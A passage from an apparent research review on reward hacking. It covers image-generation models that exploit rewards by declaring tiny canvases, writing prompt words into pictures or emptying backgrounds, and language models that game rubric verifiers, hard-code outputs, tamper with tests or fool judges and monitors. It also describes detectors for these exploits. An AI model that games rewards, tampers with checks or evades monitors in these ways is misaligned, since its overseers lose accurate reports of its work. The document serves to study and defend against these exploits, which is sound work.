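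*RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well some of these scores agree with human ratings of 900 SVG drawings made by three language models. The rank correlation was 0.55 for CLIP, 0.61 for an aesthetic predictor, and 0.79 for a language model that judged each drawing against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The models that made the drawings had not been trained to raise these scores. As with the correlated proxies discussed earlier, a score can agree fairly well with people before training and still be easy to exploit.

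### Exploits when there is a picture to copy

An SVG file specifies the size of its own canvas, and Rodriguez and colleagues' renderer originally used that size to set the image's resolution. Their model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit. The renderer then produced a tiny image, and the scoring program shrank the target to match. Both images lost most of their detail, so they looked alike and the model received a high reward.

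Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this completely by always rendering at the target's size and proportions, so the model no longer controls the resolution. The exploit is similar to editing a test file, and the best remedy in both cases is to prevent the model from changing how its output is measured.

A second exploit came from a reward for short code. If L is the length of the model's code and L₀ the length of the reference code, the reward was

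1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)².

Code of the reference length gets a reward of 0.75, code 10% shorter gets 0.84, and code half as long gets 1. With equal weights, shortening the code from the reference length by 10% increases the total reward if the other rewards fall by less than 0.09 in total. In some runs the code kept getting shorter until the output was unusable.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the length reward keeps rising below half the reference length, but their formula gives 1 to anything shorter than half. More likely, the reward pushed the model towards half the reference length and didn't penalize it for going even shorter. They tried giving −1 to anything below half, but found it more stable to start with a weight of 0.1 on the length reward and increase it during training.

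Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *RefineSVG*, where their model tended to add redundant shapes during reinforcement learning. Their length reward stays at 1 until the code is 1.5 times as long as the reference, then falls smoothly to 0 at three times the reference length. The average length fell quickly early in training, then levelled off instead of collapsing.

Rewards can safely be added when they all peak at the same output, because any weighted sum of them then peaks there too. A perfect copy of the target gets the highest possible score from pixel error, DINO and any other comparison with the target. The length reward in *RefineSVG* also gives full marks to a copy of the reference length, whereas the length reward that led to collapse gives the same copy only 0.75.

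The results for different rewards fit this explanation. The table shows the scores of Rodriguez and colleagues' smaller model after training on pixel error, on DreamSim (which combines features from several networks, including CLIP and a version of DINO), or on all the rewards together.

| Training reward | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
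| None | 7.48 | 92.60 | 17.44 |
| Pixel error | 4.77 | 95.85 | 10.90 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 | 11.30 |
| All rewards, including length | 4.55 | 96.00 | 10.75 |

Training on the pixel reward alone improved DINO and LPIPS scores, which weren't part of that reward, nearly as much as training on all the rewards together. The rewards mostly agreed, so combining them could correct few flaws in any one of them. But the table uses the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any exploit that became dominant later.

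### Exploits when there is only a text prompt

Without a target picture, different rewards can be highest for different outputs. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a model to draw from text prompts, with CLIP providing part of the reward. The model learned to write the prompt in the picture. CLIP responds to written words as well as to objects, so a picture containing the words "purple clipboard" can get a high score without showing a clipboard.

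Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements that spell out the prompt before rendering, and by adding a language-model judge to the reward. Deleting text elements blocks only the easiest version of the exploit, because a model can also draw letters as ordinary shapes. The deletion can also remove text that belongs in the picture, such as the word on a stop sign. The judge should help in both cases, but they don't report how often the exploit occurred before and after these changes. They also evaluated the final drawings with a judge from the same Qwen2.5-VL family as a judge used in training, so the trained model may have learned to fit biases that the two judges share.

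#### Training on three scores at once

Ran and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO to draw from text, changing only the reward between versions. One version used a weighted combination of CLIP, an aesthetic score and HPS. Another used a single rubric for all prompts, and the third used a separate rubric for each prompt. The table shows the results on icons. The rubric score comes from GPT-5-mini, a judge not used in training.

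| Training reward | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPS | Rubric score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 4.424 | 0.234 | 0.395 | 0.3k |
| CLIP + aesthetic + HPS | 0.232 | 6.210 | 0.239 | 0.262 | 6.3k |
| One rubric for all prompts | 0.266 | 4.793 | 0.244 | 0.591 | 0.3k |
| A rubric for each prompt | 0.269 | 4.873 | 0.247 | 0.683 | 0.7k |

With the combined reward, the model covered its icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration. The aesthetic score rose far above that of any other version. CLIP and the rubric score fell below where they started, even though CLIP was part of the reward.

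The scales of the scores help explain why. The aesthetic score rose by 1.79 and CLIP fell by 0.034, so the weighted total rose unless CLIP had more than fifty times the weight of the aesthetic score. This is the variance problem that *MO-GRPO* describes. Standardising each score, as that paper proposes, would help, though the aesthetic score might still be the easiest to raise. Ran and colleagues conclude that the optimiser favours whichever signal is easiest to inflate, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of how easy a score is to raise from the effect of its scale.

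Training capped responses at 4,096 tokens, but the average icon at test time took about 6,300. If the two counts are comparable, training can't have rewarded complete drawings of that length. The model may have learned to keep adding strokes and then failed to stop when there was no cap.

On illustrations, the combined reward raised the aesthetic score from 4.309 to 6.697 and lowered CLIP from 0.244 to 0.196, but the rubric score rose slightly, from 0.432 to 0.464. On icons, the rubric score fell, and the fall is much too large to be sampling noise, since the untrained model's score varied by only about 0.016 between repeated tests. However, repeated tests of one model don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

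None of these runs had a KL penalty. Rodriguez and colleagues also left it out, as did Liu and colleagues. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the reward rose further without the penalty. That makes sense when there is a target picture, but it is less reassuring when the reward is easy to exploit.

### Rubrics in place of a single score

For the best-performing version, Ran and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a rubric for each of about 31,000 prompts, at a total cost of about $2,000. Each rubric has six items:

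- whether the overall concept is recognisable
- whether its main parts are present
- the quality of the shapes
- the composition
- the finish
- the consistency of style

Claude also drew an example picture for each rubric, and Ran and colleagues discarded the rubric if the training judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored the picture below 0.9. During training, the judge scored each drawing from 0 to 1 on every rubric item, and the reward was the weighted average of these scores.

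A rubric still adds up several scores, so a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. The weights here are 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5. A polished drawing of the wrong object could score 0 on the first two items and 1 on the rest, for a reward of 19/29, or 0.66. A crude drawing of the right object that scores 1 on the first two items and 0.4 on the rest gets 0.61. Giving credit for appearance only when the content is right, as Li and colleagues' gating does, would rank the crude drawing higher.

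The exploit of writing the prompt into the picture returned when Ran and colleagues tested a rubric with stricter scoring, five items about content and structure, and no item for style. They added a penalty for readable text related to the prompt, but the model increasingly wrote such text. Its rubric score on illustrations was 0.536, compared with 0.693 for the standard rubrics.

The penalty was probably too small. The five items had a total weight of 24 and the penalty a weight of −2, so clear text lowered the reward by at most 2/24 of a point. Two of the items, with a combined weight of 10, measured whether the meaning and the main parts were readable. If writing the prompt raised the scores on those two items by more than 0.2 on average, it raised the total reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a stricter penalty, like StepFun's for invented citations, would fail.

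#### How independent the evaluation is

The reference check is only partly independent of the reward. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B come from different developers, so a trick that works on one might not work on the other. But GPT-5-mini assessed the drawings on the same six qualities that the training rubrics covered. If those qualities leave out something people care about, neither judge would detect its loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the model trained with a single rubric, the same one GPT-5-mini used, scored lower than the model trained with a rubric for each prompt.

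Human comparisons provide better evidence. On 150 prompts, people preferred the model trained on prompt-specific rubrics to the untrained one 122 times and the untrained one 14 times, with 14 ties, which is strong evidence that training improved the drawings. Against VectorFusion, a slower method that optimises each picture separately, the count was 73 to 64 with 13 ties, which is too close to show a real preference. Yet the trained model's rubric scores were well above VectorFusion's, at 0.693 to 0.611 on illustrations and 0.683 to 0.510 on icons. The rubric score may therefore favour models trained on rubrics, even when a different judge scores the drawings.

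The human study did not include the model trained on CLIP, aesthetics and HPS, so the evidence that its icons got worse comes from GPT-5-mini's scores, the fall in CLIP score and the researchers' own description. All three indicate a decline, and a small human comparison would settle the matter.

### Object checks and preference scores in diffusion models

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, studied verifiable and preference rewards together. A diffusion model gets its reward only for the finished image, so it is hard to tell which earlier steps helped. Liang and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from a half-finished, noisy image, and used it to train two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They chose this approach instead of GRPO, which Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adapted to image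 generators in 2025.

Liang and colleagues report that the two kinds of reward led to different exploits. With preference rewards, the images converged on a few styles, colours and layouts that the preference model scored highly. With verifiable rewards such as GenEval, backgrounds became simple or disappeared, and the same structures recurred. They say the second kind of exploit is typically more severe and can appear very early in training.

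This is nearly the opposite of DeepSeek's experience with language models, where developers trusted the checkers and limited the use of preference models. The difference is probably that the right answer to a mathematics problem is most of what the user wants, while the right number of apples is only a small part of a good picture. GenEval correctly counts three apples in an image of three apples on a blank background, but its score leaves out the background, much as the cleaning robot's reward left out some of the rooms.

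The researchers support the claim about severity only with their own observations and example images. They don't report a hack rate or human ratings of the backgrounds, so it isn't clear how much worse one kind of exploit is or how much earlier it appears.

#### What a KL penalty changes

Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward but didn't prevent reward hacking. Runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar exploits when they reached similar rewards. Comparing runs at equal reward is the right approach, because after a fixed number of steps, a penalty can appear to prevent hacking when it has only slowed training. Measuring image quality at each reward level would make the comparison much stronger.

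The finding is slightly surprising in theory. Under the filter baseline, which is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, a blank background should gain no advantage over a detailed one if both images pass the object check. There are at least two possible explanations. Actual training may be far from that ideal, or the original model may pass the check mostly when it draws simple scenes, since placing the right objects is easier without a background. In the second case, selecting the images that pass is enough to make blank backgrounds more common. Counting blank backgrounds among the original model's passing images would show which explanation is right.

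#### Training on the rewards together

Liang and colleagues report that adding a preference reward to GenEval produced richer scenes that still contained the required objects. The exploit appeared later and was less severe, but it could still dominate with enough training, so they recommend stopping early.

They also trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, with equal weights and the same number of prompts for each. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last column is the share of the gain from training on one reward alone that remained in joint training.

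| Score | Before training | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 | 93% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 73% |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 | 66% |

On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, joint training kept 71% of the gain on GenEval, 78% on HPSv2.1 and 55% on CLIP. All three scores rose well above their starting values on both models, so the easiest reward did not stop the others from improving within the 300 iterations. Liang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to conflict between the rewards. But each reward also had only a third of the prompts, which would slow progress even without conflict.

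Joint training may also delay hacking only because the model trains on fewer GenEval prompts, and so takes longer to learn any exploit of GenEval, whatever the other prompts reward. To show that the preference reward protects image quality, the researchers would have to compare models at the same GenEval score, as they did for the KL penalty.

The training set-up also seems to be a task mixture rather than a set of combined rewards, because each prompt comes with its own type of reward. The preference model doesn't score the images drawn for GenEval prompts, so any protection it gives against reward hacking on those prompts has to come through shared parameters. If detailed backgrounds earn more reward on the preference prompts, the model may start drawing them for GenEval prompts too. But if it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it could draw detailed scenes for one and blank backgrounds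 for the other. Applying both rewards to the same image would prevent that, but a high preference score might then make up for a missing object.

How training scales rewards may matter as much as which rewards it uses. In joint training on the newer model, Liang and colleagues' method reached 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1, while GRPO reached 0.771 and 0.339. They credit their lead on GenEval to the critic. However, their method divides all the advantages in a batch by one standard deviation, much as *VectorGym* does. This scaling favours right-or-wrong checks more than GRPO's does, which alone could produce a higher GenEval score and a lower preference score.

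### Whether added rewards protect image quality

The experiments support both the view that rewards check one another and the view that training inflates the easiest one. Which view holds depends on how much of one reward the model has to give up to gain another. When a model copies a target picture, the rewards peak together, so near a perfect copy it gains nothing by trading one for another. When it draws icons from text, dense decoration can raise the aesthetic score a great deal while lowering the CLIP score only a little. Adding HPS as a third score didn't help there because it rose slightly too.

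GenEval and a preference reward lie between these cases. A picture can have the right objects and a detailed background, so the two rewards are compatible in principle, but each still has its own weaknesses. Once nearly every image passes GenEval, the check has little influence, and further training mostly raises the preference score, partly through the repeated styles that Liang and colleagues observed. In the theorem on combined rewards, by contrast, the easy reward dominates training while the hard one remains unsolved.

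If a model is trained on a preference score, a higher score doesn't show that its images improved. Liang and colleagues used PickScore only to train other models, so it could serve as a partial check on the model they trained with GenEval and HPSv2.1. But PickScore was also trained on people's choices and may share some of HPSv2.1's biases, so human ratings would be a better check. The most informative experiment would compare three models at the same GenEval score: one trained on GenEval alone, one also trained with a preference reward on separate prompts, and one trained with both rewards on the same images.

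## Detecting exploitation by checking rewards against independent evidence

When researchers plant an exploit, such as an answer file beside a game, a program can count how often a model uses it. Developers of a real training run don't know in advance which exploits their verifiers allow. But they can rescore the same responses with a check that wasn't used in training and see whether the two scores rise and fall together. In a task mixture, they need to do this separately for each task.

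In an invented example, task A supplies 80% of the prompts, task B supplies 20%, and a reference check provides the true score.

| | Proxy before | Proxy after | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Task B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.676 | 0.58 | 0.566 |

The average true score falls by only 1.4 points, even though the score on task B falls by 15. Sampling error makes the fall in the average hard to detect. Suppose each response is scored right or wrong, and developers check 1,000 responses before training and 1,000 after, in the same 80:20 proportions. The change in the average then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the fall itself. The change on task B has a standard error of about 4.9 points, with only 200 responses checked each time, but the loss is about three times that large.

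### Monitoring each data source

*V-Triune*, a training system from the Chinese developer MiniMax and several universities, keeps separate records for each source of data. In *One RL to See Them All* (2025), its developers used it to train Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 47,700 samples from 18 sources. The samples covered mathematics, science, charts, puzzles, counting, reading text and two kinds of object location. Each sample carries a label that names its source, its verifier and the weights of its rewards. For each source, the system logs:

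- the reward, split into accuracy, format and box overlap
- the length of correct and incorrect responses, and how many hit the length limit
- how often the model appears to reconsider its answer
- box overlap at fixed thresholds, the size of the gradients and some example responses

The fixed thresholds are useful because the reward for locating objects changes during training. A box earns a reward equal to its IoU if the IoU reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. The threshold is 0.85 for the first 10% of training steps, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. If the model's boxes stayed the same, its reward would drop each time the threshold rose, so the reward curve alone can't show whether the boxes are improving.

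The developers chose this schedule after trying fixed thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse. With 0.99, it learned slowly because early attempts earned almost nothing. They attribute the decline to coarse boxes earning nearly equal rewards. This only partly explains it, since by their formula an IoU of 0.9 earns more than an IoU of 0.6, and GRPO magnifies small differences. The final threshold is so strict that a box 100 pixels wide that sits one pixel too far to the side has an IoU of 0.98 and earns nothing. At that precision, the reward probably depends partly on how the annotator happened to draw the box.

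The logs showed two faults. Object detection collapsed after several dozen steps, and the gradient records suggested that the cause was in the part of the network that processes images, so the developers froze that part. The model also sometimes wrote the placeholder symbols that stand for images, which could make training fail.

Neither fault was reward hacking, which developers can easily miss in this kind of log because much of it records the training reward itself. In the invented example, a log by source would show task B's reward rising from 0.50 to 0.90, which would look like the run's greatest success. Developers can use the log to decide where to look, but they still need a reference check to learn what happened.

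### A panel of judges for rubric rewards

Open-ended medical questions have no answer key, so the reference check usually has to come from another judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, averaging about 26 criteria. A language model decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of those criteria.

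One study compared two training verifiers, the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the model's responses to 300 test questions. The panel and the training verifier used the same rubrics on the same responses, so any gap between their scores came from the judges.

Their main measure is

exploitation rate = P(all three panel judges reject a criterion, given that the verifier newly credits it),

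weighted by the importance of each criterion. "Newly" means that the verifier did not credit the criterion 25 steps earlier. Like the newly rewarded failure rate in the safety-question experiments, this measure concentrates on what training has just reinforced.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

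A test before training would have made GPT-4o-mini look like a much better verifier. Judged by the panel's majority vote, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria on the original model's responses. Among new credits, the share that were wrong was far higher, partly because this measure excludes criteria the verifier correctly rejected.

The exploitation rate can rise even when exploitation does not. If a model goes from 60 sound and 40 unsound new credits to 20 sound and 40 unsound ones, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvement has slowed. In this study, other evidence suggests that exploitation did increase. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the model was gaining credit that the panel did not give. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained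 with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly credited a response with meeting a rubric criterion, and used GPT-5.4 to describe the errors. In about a third of the cases, the criterion had two requirements and the response met only one, as when a rubric asks for a drug and its dose and the response gives only the drug. In other cases, the verifier inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would be an easy fix to try.

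#### When the rubric is at fault

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of judges to compare the original model with the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

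On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics scored the trained model 1.07 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this pattern because about 90% of their weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depends on whether claims are true or whether the response avoids something undesirable. A long response with many claims therefore has more chances to earn credit, and a false claim lowers its score very little.

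This is reward hacking only if the judges without rubrics are closer to what the designers want. Conciseness scores changed the most, and a dislike of long answers may have influenced the other scores. The fall in factual correctness is more serious, and physicians could check it directly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as people agree with each other, but that doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences. HealthBench can't settle the question either. It recorded an improvement in the same training run that the judges without rubrics marked down, but about 76% of its rubric weight rewards the presence of something, so it may share the flaw.

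If a panel of judges using the verifier's rubric disagrees with the verifier, developers need a better verifier. If judges reach different verdicts without the rubric, developers should revise the rubric, for example by adding criteria for false or irrelevant claims.

### Changing a problem's surface but not its logic

Some tasks allow an independent check without a judge. For example, Helff and colleagues used a renaming test called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing on their train puzzles. It gives every train and car a new name but leaves colours and other properties unchanged, so a response that relies on names fails when a program checks it again.

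The test exposed two forms of the exploit. Some responses listed the eastbound trains. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, as in "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". A filter for lists of trains would miss this second form, but renaming catches both. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured concealment. A simpler possibility is that the model was trying to follow the instruction to write a rule.

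Models that the researchers believe were not trained on verifiable rewards never used the exploit. OLMo-3 32B, which was trained on them, never used it either, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of this training, used it on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. This fits the idea that models discover exploits when trained for longer, although 13 cases from one pair of models is weak evidence.

A rule can pass the renaming test without being sound. Renaming leaves the trains' properties unchanged, so a model could still identify each eastbound train by describing it in enough detail. Such a rule would pass both checks but fail on new trains, so it would be useful to test rules on new trains as well.

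The method also needs a response that a program can rerun, such as a rule or a piece of code. If the response is just an answer such as "7", researchers have to change the problem and ask the model again, as Xu did by shuffling video frames. Some answers will then change by chance, which makes the result harder to interpret. If developers adopt the stricter check as the training reward, as Helff and colleagues did in one run, the check is no longer independent evidence about that run.

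### Testing the verifier directly

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a verifier before any model trains on it. For example, a code verifier might run only the tests that the model can see, or treat printed text as proof that a program works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such weaknesses by fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which one program feeds another many unusual inputs to find those that the second program handles wrongly. Fuzzing could extend the unit tests that Zhipu AI recommends, because it can generate cases that no developer had thought of.

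The same idea works for learned rewards. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its answer. The researchers used GPT-4o to change solutions in eight ways and measured

ΔR = reward for the changed version − reward for the original.

The change in reward, ΔR, should be close to zero if an edit preserves the solution's meaning and strongly negative if it makes the solution wrong or irrelevant. The test covered two reward models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, and changes in style hardly affected the rewards from either. When the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question, Skywork's reward typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's stayed high.

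A model trained on the Qwen score might therefore learn to write one tidy solution and repeat it for every question. Exploits of this kind, where the same response works everywhere, spread most in the multiplication experiment. The model might not learn this one in training, since most models in the Countdown experiments did not learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone. A weakness found by this test is still worth fixing, especially since the test needs no training run.

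### Training a second model to find exploits

Hand-written changes cover only the weaknesses that researchers think of. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model, the Hacker, to find exploits and another, the Auditor, to recognise them.

The Hacker is a language model rewarded for scoring highly on a fixed preference model and for avoiding detection by the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that takes as input the preference model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes just before its final score. It learns to distinguish responses that people preferred from suspicious responses by the Hacker.

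A high reward alone doesn't make a response suspicious, because the Hacker may have written a good answer. Beigi and colleagues therefore compute

S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how much more reward the Hacker's response gets than the response people preferred. C measures how similarly the Hacker's response and the preferred response differ from the rejected one in the preference model's activations. When G is 2, the suspicion score is 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.8 if C is 0.1.

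In the second stage, a new model trains on the preference score multiplied by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's estimate that a response is genuine and γ sets how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%.

Those two values of A are the Auditor's averages for 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The preference model gave the two groups almost the same average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, using only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about exploitation that the text doesn't fully reveal. But the genuine responses came from the preference dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart, which GPT-4 wasn't trained to do. A fairer test would use good and bad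 responses from the same model.

The results after training, for Llama-3.1-8B, are more convincing. Here "sycophancy" means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and "gaming" means hard-coding outputs or tampering with tests, as classified by GPT-4.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained preference model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
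| Gaming in code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The third column comes from retraining the preference model on the Hacker's responses, so the Auditor adds something beyond better training data. The last row is a good independent check because it uses held-out tests to count the code problems each model solved. The method reduced gaming, but gaming was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

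The Auditor is less suited to raising alarms early in a run, when exploits are rare. For code, it wrongly flags 5.6% of genuine responses and misses 5.2% of exploits. If 20 of 1,000 responses are exploits, it flags about 19 of them along with about 55 genuine ones. Such errors can be tolerable when flags are used to reduce a reward gradually, but a developer who investigated every flag would find mostly genuine responses.

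#### Auditing across tasks

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether exploits and their detection carry over between tasks. A Hacker's sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7% after it was trained only to game code problems. This suggests that exploits can spread to tasks where they earn no reward, but the test needs a control, because a model trained to solve the same problems honestly might also have become more sycophantic.

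Detection carried over less well from one problem to another. The researchers measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 0.5 is guessing. An Auditor trained on code reached 0.84 on code. When an Auditor was trained on code and tested on sycophancy or excessive length, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. Training one Auditor on all three problems worked nearly as well as training separate ones. Developers who mix tasks should therefore train the auditor on examples from every kind of task, because one that works on chat may do little better than guessing on code.

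### Shared errors between judges

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of the bad responses of some kind. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of those responses get past all three, but if the judges share the same weakness, they all accept the same 10%, and training will make those responses more common.

Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing judges from three developers. But one judge, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, which also made both training verifiers. The exploitation rate counts only criteria that all three judges reject, so if GPT-5.4 shares a weakness with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4's vote is enough to keep the exploit out of the count. Reporting each judge's rejections separately would show how much this affects the rate.

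Training can also produce responses that fool a judge it never used. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a model trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger "gold" judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Researchers at Aether Research report in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* that training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception detector less reliable.

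*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the training reward because a single judge's judgments can vary with the order and length of responses, and even between repeated runs. This should make the reward harder to exploit, but developers then need another judge, or people, to check the result.

A check can be tested on cases where the answer is known. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave judges hidden biases, such as a bonus for self-praise, and recorded when each of six models began to exploit them. The starting points ranged from step 68 to step 478. In one run, the researchers could only narrow the start to between steps 301 and 443, although they knew what the hidden bonus was. Even a very good detector may therefore be unable to identify exactly when hacking began.

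### The cost of checking

The panel in the rubric study graded 300 responses at each checkpoint, which takes at least 900 calls to expensive models for each type of question. A mixture of ten such tasks would need at least 9,000 calls every 25 steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that takes fewer resources to compute, the self-internalization gap. The model is given the rubric and writes ten responses to each question. A program then calculates how much less probable the same responses are when the model is given only the question. A small gap means the model already writes much as it would with the rubric.

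In each of the four main runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. Two curves that both rise for most of a run often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, while GPT-4o-mini's reward rose almost to the end. The signal could help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a bad rubric, because a model that has fully absorbed a bad rubric will also have a small gap.

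Another way to save money is to check only the responses where an exploit would matter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained to repair software, describes an extra judge that examines only solutions that pass the tests. If a fifth of solutions pass, this costs a fifth as much as judging them all. Solutions that the judge classifies as hacks earn no reward, so the judge becomes part of the reward and the developers need other evidence as well. They also look for nearly identical solutions that received different grades, which can expose a faulty verifier even when nobody knows the right answer.

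Some detectors avoid the work of gathering independent evidence only by assuming that the true reward is known. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on games and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of all hacks, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks. But two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, which is possible in a simulation because researchers can define both. A developer who could calculate the true reward for every response would train on it instead of the proxy.

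### When there is no settled answer

Perceptual rewards are the hardest to check because people disagree about what makes a picture good. If a model starts drawing plain backgrounds, a rater who wants icons may like the change more than one who wants illustrations. A disagreement between the reward and one rater is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. Checking the reward against another preference model may also fail to reveal an exploit, because that model may share the reward's biases.

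Developers can check the parts of a picture that have a right answer, such as the number of objects or the spelling of a word, with a different program from the one used in training. For the parts that are a matter of taste, they can ask people to compare pictures from before and after training, telling them what the pictures are for but not which is which. These human comparisons are slow to collect. It takes about 400 to give a preference rate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is barely enough to notice a shift from 50% to 45%. Doing that for five visual tasks at 20 checkpoints would take 40,000 comparisons, so most developers would have to reserve human ratings for a few checkpoints and for tasks whose reward has risen unusually fast.

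## Detecting exploitation from outputs, reasoning and internal activations

Judge panels and human ratings cost too much to use on every response. Developers can check far more responses with detectors that use data a training run already produces, namely the response, the reasoning before it and the network's internal activations. Some researchers also try to forecast an exploit while it is still rare.

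### Reading the transcript

The simplest of these detectors is a language model that reads a transcript and estimates the probability that it contains reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converted eleven public datasets into a common format to compare such detectors. The examples range from recommendation letters padded with superlatives to coding agents that replace the program checking their work. The main test used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets to compare six language models that had no special training in detecting reward hacking.

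The main measure is AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used to test the Auditor), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest response. The six models scored between 0.817 and 0.962. The table omits Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the test was complete. In the last three columns, a transcript counts as flagged if the detector's estimate is above 50%.

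| Detector | AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, other transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold. GPT-5 Nano ranks most exploits above most honest responses, but its estimates tend to be too high, so it flags more than a third of honest responses. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but developers would need labelled examples to choose it.

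The four better detectors did worse on the two datasets of agents that use tools over many turns, mostly because they missed more exploits. The share they caught fell by 25 to 28 percentage points. An exploit may be harder to notice among many legitimate steps, but these two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, exploits and labelling, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

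Giving a detector more text doesn't always improve detection. Removing the written reasoning from transcripts raised the AUROC of a small detector, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. On a separate set of 800 transcripts, the same change lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. No detector scored above 0.655 when given only the reasoning.

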